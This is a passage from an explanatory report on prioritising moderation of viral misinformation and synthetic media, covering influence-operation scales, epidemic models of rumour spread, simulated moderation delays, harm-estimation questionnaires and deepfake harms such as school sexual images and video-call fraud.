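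| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operation stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

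Investigators can apply the scale without a platform's private data, because they can observe most of these crossings from outside. The sixth category mixes spread with severity. Read literally, it includes a campaign that calls for violence even if only a handful of people see it.

OpenAI uses the scale to rate the operations whose ChatGPT accounts it bans. None of the five operations in its May 2024 report scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put a Chinese campaign about tariffs and technology in Category 1, because it stayed on X and most of its posts drew little or no engagement.

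In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to a Russian operation in Latin America that it called Dark Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a fake email from the operation that appeared to be from education officials in Lima. It told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Peruvian and Polish media ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not take their reports of success at face value.

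The same OpenAI report rates an Iranian operation Category 4 for placing almost 100 articles in real outlets under fake bylines, but Category 2 for its social media comments, which drew little engagement. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A moderator who watched only the comments would have seen no reason to review the operation.

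The scale's main weakness for triage is that its higher categories describe events that have already happened. An operation reaches Category 4, for example, only after journalists have repeated the story. A platform or election body can still treat a crossing as a warning, for example by moving a post up the queue when a copy appears on a second platform or a reporter asks about it.

The scale also works poorly for some operations. In April 2025, Anthropic reported disrupting a service that ran fake personas to promote clients' political views, and it called for additional measures for operations that work by building relationships and joining communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up that criticism and argues that the gap will probably widen as AI makes such operations easier. Neither the scale nor a velocity threshold would give much warning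 of someone who spends months gaining the trust of one small group.

### How the signals mislead

People can buy followers and shares, or take over old accounts that already have followers. OpenAI investigated an X account called Focus Lens News that had 17,000 followers. The account was created in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days, and then posted nothing until mid-2024. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably compromised and repurposed it, and advised caution about the follower count.

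Fake engagement can waste reviewers' time by pushing a harmless post to the top of the review queue. It can also make a harmful post look more popular than it is, but a platform can't ignore such a post, because its recommendation system may respond to the fake shares by showing it to real people. One defence is to give less weight to shares from accounts that are new, have few followers or act together. OpenAI found all three signs among X accounts linked to the tariffs campaign, several of which quoted the same post within a few hours.

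Someone who wants to avoid attention can do the reverse and split a post into many slightly different copies. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, said of people who spread disinformation that "you can just keep tweaking the post a little bit" until some versions get past moderation, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). This also gets a post past a speed threshold. Forty copies with 2,000 views an hour each total 80,000, but none comes near a limit of 50,000. Claims also split without anyone planning it. The 1,774 cascades in Gupta and colleagues' data came from 295 claims, about six per claim.

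Platforms can answer this by using fingerprints to group near-identical files and adding up the views of the whole group. But they also need to track captions. In February 2023, the news site The Post Millennial posted the Biden draft video mentioned earlier, with a caption that said it was AI-generated. Tonello and colleagues found that another X account, Patriot Oasis, reposted it as "BREAKING" news and got more than eight million views, despite having fewer followers than The Post Millennial. A fingerprint would put both posts in one group, so slowing the whole group would also slow the post that disclosed the AI.

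View counts from different platforms are hard to compare because each company decides what a view is. X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, even if they scroll past it. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a short video starts to play or replays, so one person can add several. A threshold of 50,000 views therefore means something different on each service, and an election office that adds up the public view counts can't tell how many people have seen a claim.

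A large view count can mislead, even on one platform. In 2025, OpenAI looked again at an operation it had rated Category 3 the year before. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them. The operation's most retweeted post on X had four retweets.

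## What epidemic models say about the cost of delay

Spotting a fast-spreading post early is worth the effort only if acting early prevents much more than acting late. Researchers mostly estimate the difference with models from epidemiology. A 1964 paper in *Nature* by D. J. Daley and D. G. Kendall compared rumours with epidemics.

### A rumour as an infection

The simplest model divides N people into three groups. S people are susceptible, meaning that they have not shared the rumour but might. I people are spreading it (the I stands for "infected"). R people have stopped spreading it, or never will ("removed"). Three equations describe how the groups change:

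dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N is the number of people who start spreading the rumour each day. β is how many people a single spreader would recruit per day if everyone else were susceptible. Online, β depends on how many people see a spreader's posts and what share of them pass the rumour on, so a platform lowers it by demoting posts or making sharing slower. S/N is the share of people who are still susceptible. As it falls, more of each post's audience has already shared the rumour or lost interest. γ is the rate at which spreaders stop, because they get bored, their posts sink down other people's feeds or a moderator deletes the posts. A spreader stays active for 1/γ days on average.

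The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of new spreaders that one spreader recruits when everyone is susceptible. A rumour grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the share z of people who eventually spread the rumour satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0·z).

In the basic SIR model, 18% of people eventually spread a rumour with an R0 of 1.1, compared with 58% at 1.5 and 92% at 2.7. The effect of a small reduction in sharing can therefore be large or negligible, depending on R0. Cutting the transmission rate β by 10% lowers an R0 of 1.1 to 0.99, and the rumour dies out. The same cut lowers an R0 of 2.7 to 2.43, and 88% of people still spread the rumour.

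In this model, the number of spreaders at first doubles every ln 2/(β − γ) days, so a platform that waits that long to act has twice as many spreaders to deal with.

### Fact-checking, deletion and prebunking

Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2021), in *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, fitted this model to the theory that 5G mobile networks caused or worsened COVID-19. Believers attacked more than 70 phone masts in the UK. The researchers counted 5,611 uses of ten hashtags, such as #5gcoronavirus, on Twitter in 2020. The hashtags first appeared in late January and peaked in early April.

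In the best fit, β was 0.3 and γ was 0.11 per day, so R0 was 2.7 and each person spread the theory for about nine days. The fit also put 29% of the population in the removed group from the start, so an early spreader recruited about 1.9 others instead of 2.7. If nobody intervened, 77% of the susceptible people would eventually spread the theory.

Kauk and colleagues then simulated two countermeasures, fact-checking and deletion. Fact-checking meant telling the public why the theory was false before people adopted it, which moved susceptible people straight into the removed group, at up to 5% a week. Deletion moved spreaders into the removed group, at up to 25% a week. The table shows the share of susceptible people who ended up spreading the theory at these maximum rates.

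| Countermeasure | Starting after two weeks | Starting after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 16% | 43% |
| Deletion | 54% | 55% |
| Both | 3% | 22% |

When the measures started only two weeks before the April peak, fact-checking did almost nothing, and both together still left 41%.

Fact-checking works by reducing the number of people susceptible to the theory, so it needs weeks to take effect before the theory spreads widely. Deletion shortens the time each person spends spreading the theory from about nine days to seven. That lowers the number of people an early spreader recruits from 1.9 to about 1.5, which slows the theory without stopping it. Moderators would have had to delete nearly three times as fast to get that number below 1. Starting deletion after six weeks was almost as good as starting after two because most of the spread came later.

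The finding that fact-checking works better than deletion is weak because it depends on the rates of 5% and 25%, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the fact-checking rate arbitrarily. The data were also counts of hashtags instead of people, left out retweets and included some users who were mocking the theory. The model underestimated the April peak and missed the smaller bursts that followed.

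*IPSR Model* (Rai, Sharma and Meena, 2025) adds a group of people who have received prebunking, a warning about misleading tactics before a rumour appears. In its simulations, a spreader recruits others at a rate of 0.1 and stops at a rate of 0.04, so R0 is 2.5. If prebunking cuts the recruitment rate to 0.01, R0 falls below 1 only when more than two thirds of people have received it. If prebunking halves the recruitment rate, R0 is still 1.25 when everyone has received it.

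People also forget prebunking. If a campaign reaches 1% of the remaining population in each time step and 2% of the prebunked forget, the prebunked share settles at one third, which is too low to stop the rumour even with the more effective prebunking. Rai and colleagues used no real data and assumed that everyone has the same number of contacts, so the thresholds are only illustrative. But forgetting is still a good reason to run such a campaign shortly before an election.

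Models with a time lag need careful reading because the lag may not represent slow moderation. *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (Alyami, Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) concludes that longer delays make outbreaks worse, but its results for growing rumours mostly show the opposite. With an R0 of 2, lengthening the lag from 0 to 10 time units lowered the peak share of spreaders from 9.7% to 5.4% and the rumour's final reach from 81% to 74%. In the paper's equations, the lag comes between one person spreading the rumour and the next person being exposed to it, so a longer lag slows the rumour.

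### How many views are still to come

Kauk and colleagues counted a response after two weeks as early, but most single posts are finished within a day. For those, a simpler calculation is more useful. Suppose that the rate at which a post gains views halves every H hours. After a delay of t hours, the share of its lifetime views still to come is

2^(−t/H).

If an intervention then prevents a share e of the remaining views, the lifetime reduction is e × 2^(−t/H).

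For example, someone posts a fabricated recording of a candidate at noon, and it would get 100,000 views if nobody intervened. It gets half of its remaining views every 80 minutes, the median half-life that Pfeffer and colleagues found for tweets. By 4 p.m., three half-lives later, it has had 87,500 views, so removing it prevents 12.5% of its lifetime views. Demotion that blocks 60% of the remaining views would prevent 7.5% of lifetime views at 4 p.m., but 30% at 1.20 p.m. A partial measure after 80 minutes therefore prevents more than twice as many views as complete removal after four hours.

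Half-lives differ widely between platforms. The table uses the 80-minute figure for X. Its figures for the other platforms come from an earlier survey, as cited in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023). The last three columns show the share of views still to come.

| Platform | Half-life | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
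| X | 80 minutes | 59% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | 21% | Under 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 87% | 44% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | Over 99% | 99% | 92% |

These figures are rough. The same survey gives Twitter a half-life of 24 minutes, less than a third of the figure in the table. The half-lives of a few hours for YouTube news videos, mentioned earlier, are much shorter than 8.8 days partly because they cover only the first day's views. Even so, a four-hour check that would be nearly useless on X could still protect most of the audience on YouTube.

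The formula assumes that a post's views start to decline as soon as it is posted. That is reasonable for ordinary tweets, whose views per second peak on average 72 seconds after posting, according to Pfeffer and colleagues. The assumption is wrong for a post like the photograph of the flooded school, whose hourly views were still doubling. Nearly all of its audience was still to come, and the formula should count time only from when its views peak.

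The formula also assumes a constant half-life, but attention seems to fade more slowly as a post gets older. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled about 758,000 tweets from 2022 tagged #climatescam, #americafirst or a close variant of #americafirst. In their model, each post triggers further posts at a rate that falls as a power law, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. The typical #climatescam post got half of its direct responses within 7.5 minutes. If that half-life were constant, almost none of the direct responses would be left to come after a day, but under their power law about 14% would be.

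Removing a post prevents both the direct responses to it and the further responses those would have triggered. If each post triggers n others on average, and n is below 1, a chain that starts with one post averages 1/(1 − n) posts. For #climatescam, n was 0.75, so the average chain had four posts. Removing every harmful post 24 hours after it appears lowers n to about 0.65 and the chain to 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, n was 0.44 and the reduction was 13%. Late removal therefore prevents a larger share of posts when content is more viral, and Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that people who flag harmful content should concentrate on posts with n above 0.8.

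### Simulating the 2020 US election

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022), Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues applied an epidemic-style model to a much larger body of data. From 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election, they identified 430 stories that included false, exaggerated or misleading claims. Within these stories they found 544 events, periods in which posts about a story rose quickly and fell back. They kept the 454 that their model could reproduce, which contained about 10.5 million tweets, retweets, replies and quote tweets.

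The model moves forward in steps of five minutes. It tracks a quantity called virality, v, which represents how visible a story is at that moment:

expected posts in step t = e^(a + b·v(t−1))

v(t) = v(t−1)·δ·e^(−λt) + log(followers of everyone who posted in step t−1)

Here a sets the baseline rate of posting, and b sets how strongly virality drives new posts. δ and λ make virality decay, as people tire of a story they have seen and other topics compete for their attention. Each new post adds to virality according to its author's follower count, so one post from an account with millions of followers can revive a fading story.

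Bak-Coleman and colleagues fitted these values to each event separately. They simulated every event 500 times from its first posts, drawing follower counts from the accounts that had taken part. Without any intervention, the simulated total came within 4% of the real total. They then repeated the simulations with various interventions.

| Simulated intervention | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
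| Remove everything about the story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Every user shares 10% less from the start | 26.4% |
| Every user shares 20% less from the start | 40.3% |
| Modest combination of measures | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination of measures | 63.0% |

The two removal results fit the formula 2^(−t/H) with a half-life H of about five hours, nearly four times that of the median tweet. A story lasts longer than any single tweet about it because new people keep posting, so a team that can act on every post making a claim has more time than a team that acts on one post.

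Cutting virality by 10% seems to work almost as well as removing everything, but it means cutting the audience by far more than 10%, because virality adds up logarithms of follower counts. If accounts with a million followers between them post about a story, a 10% cut in the logarithm has the same effect as reducing their audience to about 250,000. A platform that showed posts to 10% fewer people should expect something closer to the 26.4% in the table, and less if it waited four hours.

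All these results assume that the platform acts on every event. If it acts on a random fifth of them, removal after four hours should prevent about 11% of posts instead of 55.6%. The events differed in size by several orders of magnitude, so a platform that picked the largest fifth would prevent far more. But it would have to recognise them within hours, when forecasts of a post's growth are often wrong by a factor of two or three.

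In the modest combination, the platform cut the virality of 5% of content by 10% after two hours and removed a fifth of that content after four hours. Users shared 10% less. Accounts that Twitter had already removed stayed banned, and the platform banned other verified or very large accounts the third time they spread a false story. The stronger combination doubled or tightened most of these measures and halved the response times. Fast action affected only 5% to 10% of content, so most of the benefit must have come from the reduced sharing and the bans, which makes the combined figures poor evidence for the value of speed.

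Nobody has tested these predictions on a real platform. Twitter may already have been using some of the interventions during the election, and the model leaves out other platforms and covers only the bursts. About a quarter of posts about a story came after its largest event, but stories with larger events also drew more discussion afterwards, so reducing the burst would probably reduce later discussion too.

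### Disagreement about a day's delay

In other simulations, acting earlier also works better, but the benefit disappears at different rates. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records that platforms must file under EU law to estimate how long illegal posts stayed online in 2024. The average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. More than 90% of the YouTube records concern copyright, and hate speech there lasted 12 days. Platforms report that they usually act within a day of a notification, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone flags the post.

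Truong and colleagues simulated about 10,000 accounts that posted and reshared messages while a moderator removed illegal ones at random times. When removal took less than nine hours on average, exposure to illegal messages fell by 95% to 100%. When removal time averaged one day, exposure fell by about 60%, and when it averaged more than 46 days, removal made almost no difference.

Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, followed 139 popular news articles on Twitter, 37 of which professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. For each article, they estimated how many users were "receptive", meaning exposed to it and likely to believe it. The average false article reached half its receptive audience within three hours. The researchers then simulated making posts that shared the false articles 75% less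 likely to appear in feeds.

| Source | Simulated action | Earlier action | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Remove harmful #americafirst posts | 20% fewer harmful posts at 2.2 hours | 13% fewer at 24 hours |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Remove all posts about a story | 93.8% fewer posts at 30 minutes | 55.6% fewer at 4 hours |
| Tokita and colleagues | Make posts 75% less visible | At least 60% fewer receptive viewers within 1 hour | At most 25% fewer after 10 hours |
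| Truong and colleagues | Remove illegal posts | 95–100% less exposure below a 9-hour average | About 60% less at a 1-day average |

For single tweets, most of the loss comes in the first minutes, and waiting 24 hours instead of 2.2 adds only seven percentage points. For stories and news articles, most of it comes in the first few hours. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, it comes over days, partly because the moderator removes many posts much sooner than the one-day average, and half of all posts within 17 hours. A 24-hour deadline could therefore look nearly useless or quite effective, depending on the model.

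### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

Each case of a disease comes from an earlier case, but much of a post's reach comes from one large account. Tokita and colleagues simulated an extra step before sharing that made each user 75% less likely to retweet a false article. In the basic epidemic model, that would cut an R0 of 2.7 to about 0.7 and end the rumour. In their simulation, it reduced the number of receptive viewers by at most 16.5%, even when it started immediately. Accounts with large followings had shared many of the articles first, and their followers saw those posts without anyone retweeting them. Making the posts 75% less visible reduced receptive viewers by up to 68.2%.

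This result seems to conflict with Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who found that 40% less sharing reduced total posts by 55.6%. But they reduced sharing by everyone who posted about a story, including the large accounts that started it, whereas the extra step affected only retweets.

Recommendation systems weaken the comparison further. On a short-video feed, software chooses most of the viewers, and a video can reach millions of people without anyone sharing it. β then depends largely on how the company sets its ranking system. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out recommended posts from accounts a user does not follow, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model does not include a recommendation system.

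A good fit between an epidemic curve and real data is not evidence of contagion. Suppose an account with two million followers posts a video at dawn. Views rise as people wake up, peak at lunchtime and fade overnight, and nobody shares it. The epidemic model could fit this curve well and produce an R0 above 1, although the true number is zero. In the model, people can encounter a rumour only through another spreader, so all growth counts as contagion.

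Schneider and Rizoiu found that each post triggers fewer than one other on average, using a model that does allow people to start posting without a prompt from an earlier post. Kauk and colleagues' R0 of 2.7 also comes from Twitter hashtags, but it counts the users one person recruits over nine days rather than direct responses to a post. Part of the gap may also come from how each model accounts for people who join in on their own.

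More detailed models have not settled which process is at work. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, let the rate of spread vary with posts' emotional tone, engagement and length. This reduced the model's error by 5.5% on tweets about COVID-19 but made only a marginal difference on a health forum. They also warn that different combinations of parameter values can produce similar curves. They did not test any interventions.

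"Infection" is also a misleading word for what these models count. Some count hashtags, others posts or people who could have seen them, and none of these measures belief. Tokita and colleagues asked about 90 Americans per article, within 48 hours of publication, whether it was true, and used the answers to estimate belief among Twitter users with similar politics. The false articles had up to 16.5 million exposures, but only 5.8 million of these, or 35%, were among users estimated to believe them. The exposure figure is an upper limit because it counts every follower of an account that shared an article. Among newly exposed users, the share estimated to believe the article fell from 42.8% in the first hour to 37.7% a day later, so a slow response misses both the largest audience and the people most likely to believe a false article.

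### What still holds without contagion

If attention to a post fades, waiting leaves fewer views to prevent, even when the post reaches people through a celebrity or a recommendation system instead of spreading from friend to friend. The same reasoning supports a mild early measure over a complete late one, and acting on all copies of a claim instead of one post.

The idea of a tipping point is much less secure. In an epidemic, reducing R0 to just below 1 ends the outbreak, so a small change in behaviour can be enough. If a few large accounts or a recommendation system supply most of the views, there is no such threshold, and the benefit is roughly proportional to the views the platform blocks. The percentages in the simulations are also unreliable as forecasts, and field measurements of notes and demotion are a better guide to the size of the effect.

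Among the articles Tokita and colleagues followed, a limit triggered only by fast spread would mostly have slowed accurate news. True articles had about ten times as many potential exposures each as false ones, and reached half of their receptive audience in two hours, compared with three for false ones.

Anyone can estimate how urgent a post is from its public view count, without assuming that it spreads like a disease. If a video gained 8,000 views in one hour and 6,000 in the next, its hourly views are falling by a quarter. If they keep falling at that rate, the video will gain another 18,000 views, half of them within about 2.4 hours. The true number is probably higher, since attention tends to fade more slowly as a post ages. If the second hour brings more views than the first, this calculation can't give a total.

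## Estimating how much harm a post could do

View counts give a rough idea of how many more people will see a post, but not of how it will affect them or the people it shows. To estimate those effects, a reviewer has to read the post and know something about its subject and timing. Meta's policy on manipulated media did not call for this until 2024, when the company revised the policy after a dispute over a seven-second video of Joe Biden.

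### The Biden video

In October 2022, President Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. He put an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to be groping her. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted the clip with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post and, when Meta left it up, appealed to the Oversight Board.

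Meta's policy covered only videos made or altered with AI that made people appear to say words they had not said. The Biden clip fell outside it because it was made with ordinary editing and misrepresented what he did, not what he said. In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up but called the policy incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". The experts the Board consulted agreed almost unanimously that the method of editing should not matter, since edits made without AI were more common and not necessarily less misleading.

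The Board asked Meta to name the harms it wanted to prevent, and gave as examples invasion of privacy, incitement to violence, hate speech, bullying, and misleading people about facts they need in order to vote. It also asked Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and instead to label the video or audio itself, along with every identical copy. The Board left photographs out for now, because Meta might catch only a few of them and so make the unlabelled ones look trustworthy. Meta would still remove false information about how to vote under a separate rule. Some members disagreed and wanted the clip removed, because it presented false evidence of a serious crime and they did not think a milder measure would prevent the harm.

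Other posts with the same clip had gone viral in January 2023, and fact-checkers had reviewed many of them. The post in this case had fewer than 30 views and no shares, so Meta's ranking system did not send it to fact-checkers. The Board found that reasonable. Harm therefore has to be estimated for each post, with its caption and audience, rather than for the file.

The Board's remedy relies on authenticity more than one might expect from its criticism. A platform can label altered media only if it knows the media are altered, and the Board wanted the labels applied regardless of context.

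Meta's new policy, announced in April 2024, considers both how an item was made and how much harm it could do. It keeps AI-made content up and labels it when users disclose it, fact-checkers advise it or Meta's systems find invisible markers, according to Axios' *Meta to broaden labeling of AI-made content* (2024). Meta also said it might add a more prominent label to digitally made or altered media that were especially likely to deceive the public about something important. It acknowledged that its old policy, written in 2020, had been too narrow (CBS News' *Meta to adjust AI policies on content*).

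Meta has seldom used the prominent label. Six users reported the AI-generated war video that supposedly showed the destruction of Haifa, but Meta decided it needed no label. In its 2026 ruling, the Oversight Board said the video should have had the "High Risk AI" label, and that Meta relied too much on users to disclose AI content and on a specialist team that seldom received such cases. Some Board members also wanted Meta to demote posts with that label or stop recommending them.

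### The parts of a harm estimate

Some posts do harm because viewers believe them and act on them, while others harm the person they show whatever viewers believe. The table breaks a harm estimate into six parts and applies them to two of the hypothetical posts described earlier, the false claim that a polling station will be closed tomorrow and the fabricated nude picture of a candidate.

| Part | What the reviewer asks | False polling-station closure | Fabricated nude picture |
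|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Viewers, the person shown or someone else? | Voters in one town | The candidate |
| Severity | How bad is it for each of them? | A lost vote | Humiliation, and perhaps harassment |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo it later? | Not after the polls close | Hardly, since viewers may keep copies |
| Time left | When does action stop helping? | When the polls close | No fixed deadline, but each new viewer adds to the harm |
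| Ability to act | What could someone who believes it do? | Stay at home | The harm does not depend on this |
| Belief | Will viewers think it is true? | Probably many will | The harm depends little on this |

When the harm depends on what viewers do, a reviewer can estimate it as

harm = future viewers × share who believe the post × share of those who act on it × harm per action.

If 6,000 more voters see the polling-station post, a third of them believe it, and a tenth of those believers stay at home, the post will keep 200 people from voting. A third is close to the share of exposures to false news articles that Tokita and colleagues attributed to likely believers. If only 5% believed the post, it would keep 30 people from voting, so the estimate depends heavily on numbers that reviewers have to guess. But they can still use it to distinguish the post from the comic video of the dancing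 mayor, which gives viewers nothing harmful to do even if they all believe it.

The fact-checkers Sehat and colleagues interviewed consider most of these parts. Almost all mentioned attacks on groups that already face prejudice, and one said that a simple child-kidnapping rumour had caused several deaths in India. Another gave the example of a message urging people to stock up now because a shop is about to close or people are looting it, which gives readers both a deadline and an action to take. Several also worried about topics the public has little information about, such as a new strain of COVID-19, because people may believe and share a claim that an expert would dismiss at once.

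A post can sound urgent without having a real deadline, as with "share before they delete this." A dull notice with the wrong polling date does have a deadline, and it becomes more dangerous as the vote approaches. The deadline is less clear in a riot or a war, but a false report of an attack probably does most of its damage while people are deciding whether to flee or retaliate.

### A questionnaire for fact-checkers

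Sehat and colleagues turned their interviews, earlier research and workshops with experts into a questionnaire called FABLE, named after its five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Slow damage to trust between people and in institutions | Does the message directly attack the election process? |
| Actionability | How likely it is to prompt directly harmful action | Does it name a person or address in a way that could lead to harm? |
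| Believability | How convincing it is to a particular community | Is there a lack of good public information that refutes it? |
| Likelihood of spread | How many people and places it may reach | Do the people spreading it have a large following? |
| Exploitativeness | Whether it plays on fear or a group's weaknesses | Does it address children or elderly people? |

A reviewer answers each question with "yes", "no" or "don't know" and counts the "yes" answers for each dimension. More "yes" answers suggest greater urgency. There is a shorter set of key questions for quick decisions. Each organisation decides how many "yes" answers make a claim urgent and which dimensions matter most.

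Sehat and colleagues compare a claim that women who get a COVID-19 vaccine can't become pregnant with a candidate's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Neither includes a call to action, so both score low on actionability, and both may spread widely. The vaccine claim may score higher on believability, while the accusation, which concerns an election, may score higher on fragmentation. FABLE doesn't determine which should come first, so the organisation has to weigh possible harm to many women's health against harm to one person's reputation and to an election.

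The polling-station post would probably get a "yes" on only a few of the questionnaire's nine actionability questions, because its caption doesn't tell anyone to do anything, threaten anyone or blame a group. Yet the post could easily keep people from voting. The actionability questions concentrate on physical harm and open calls to action, but a false statement of fact can change behaviour without either. The questionnaire does better on fragmentation, where it asks about attacks on the election process. None of its five dimensions measures reversibility, and its urgency question is about the message's tone, so an election office would need to add reversibility and the hours left before a vote.

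The worksheet has a box for the total score, although one of its four expert reviewers warned against adding the dimensions together. The warning is sound because believability has twelve questions and fragmentation has six, so a simple total lets believability count for up to twice as much for no good reason. The worksheet also suggests subtracting the "don't know" answers from the "yes" answers, which lowers the score of a post that nobody knows much about yet, often the case in its first hour.

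All four experts thought the framework matched their own understanding of harm. One said his organisation already used an informal version, and another thought it would be most useful for training. Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak validation and that the questionnaire takes time to learn. They did not test whether fact-checkers who use it prevent more harm.

### Multiplying audience by effect

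Reviewers usually have to guess how a post affects each viewer, but Allen, Watts and Rand measured the effect for COVID-19 vaccine stories. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and reported their willingness to get vaccinated before and after. Seeing one debunked claim lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average, but some claims had much more effect than others.

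The second experiment tested 90 widely shared vaccine articles on 10,122 people. A separate group rated whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar or favourable to one party, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was good or bad for people's health. Only the health rating consistently predicted how much a headline lowered willingness to get vaccinated. False headlines lowered willingness more on average, but falsity had no significant effect after controlling for the health rating. Whether the story came from a mainstream or a low-quality site made no significant difference either.

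Allen, Watts and Rand then used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021, and combined the predictions with Facebook's data on views. In simplified form, the average effect on each of Facebook's 233 million US users is the sum, over all links, of

(views of the link / 233 million) × effect of one view.

For example, links that fact-checkers had flagged had 8.7 million views, or about 0.04 per user. If each view lowered willingness by 1.5 points, the average loss would be about 0.06 points, close to the study's estimate of 0.05. The 2.28-point loss from unflagged sceptical links is about 46 times the study's estimate for flagged links. Since an unflagged link had less effect per view, these links must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

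A large share of those views came from a few stories. According to CIDRAP, more than 50 million Facebook users saw a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. That was more than six times the views of all flagged links combined. The article reported a real death and an official investigation, so fact-checkers had nothing to flag as false, but many readers probably took it as a sign that the vaccine was dangerous.

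The study estimates that without the flagged and sceptical links, about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated. That figure is much less certain than the comparison between the two groups of links. It relies on the assumptions that the tenth worrying headline a person sees has as much effect as the first, and that survey answers given right after reading a headline predict what people do weeks later. But the data left out photos, videos and text posts, which may have added to the effect.

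The flagged links may also have had few views partly because Facebook demoted them. If so, the 46-fold gap reflects what was left after moderation and is weak evidence of how much damage the flagged links would have done without it. The study therefore shows that most of the remaining harm in early 2021 came from elsewhere, but not that fact-checking false claims is a waste of time.

The health rating is the most useful result for triage, because a reviewer can judge from a headline whether it implies that something is dangerous, without waiting for a fact-check. But a high harm estimate does not justify suppressing a true story. The *Tribune* article was legitimate news, and a platform that limited it would have hidden a real death from the public. The platform could instead have reviewed the article first and added information about how rare such deaths were. Allen recommended that platforms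 prioritize reviewing content from the accounts with the most followers, "while balancing freedom of expression".

### Severe harm with a small audience

Multiplying harm by audience gives too low a score to posts that devastate one person but reach few others. In August 2024, journalists in South Korea reported that pupils were making fake sexual images of classmates and teachers and sharing them, mostly in encrypted group chats. According to Raza, the images affected more than 500 schools and had thousands of victims, and more than 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. Raza also cites an October 2024 education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers, which may be lower because many victims do not report such images.

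A sexual picture shared without consent can badly hurt the victim without going viral, because in a school, thirty viewers may be everyone the victim sees each day. The victim's report is therefore a much better trigger for action than a view count. It also makes an authenticity check unnecessary, because the picture is harmful whether it is real or fake. StopNCII.org, for example, uses fingerprints of intimate images to help platforms find copies.

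The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it taken down, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Each copy is illegal and harmful, so a platform has no reason to wait for it to spread before acting.

Fraud may need to reach only one person. In 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Scammers more commonly call with a cloned voice, posing as a grandchild in trouble or a kidnapped relative. These calls never appear in a feed, so platforms can't triage them. Banks, phone companies and the people who receive the calls have to stop them.

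Raza compared this record of harm with 438 papers on deepfake detection published from 2017 to 2025. Of the papers that addressed a specific threat, 71% concerned video of public figures. Another 111 papers concerned audio. Only one paper dealt with intimate images made by people the victim knows, one with content spread through private messages, and none with live fakes such as the Arup call. Almost all the audio papers tested detectors on recordings, which is of limited use to someone who has to decide during a phone call whether the caller is really their daughter.

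The comparison has weaknesses. Raza searched mainly machine-learning, vision and signal-processing venues, so the sample probably misses work published at security conferences. Keyword rules assigned the papers to threats, and nobody checked the assignments by hand. The harm data mix victims, complaints and money, so they can't rank harms precisely. FBI figures on fraud losses also include scams that did not use synthetic media. But there are so few papers on intimate images that even large errors would leave a wide gap.

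Raza accepts that the 2028 elections could still bring the political catastrophe that researchers expected. She argues only that the next research project would prevent more harm if it dealt with fraud or intimate images. She also answers critics who say these harms are problems of crime and policing, not of AI, by arguing that cheap tools allowed the harms to reach their present scale.

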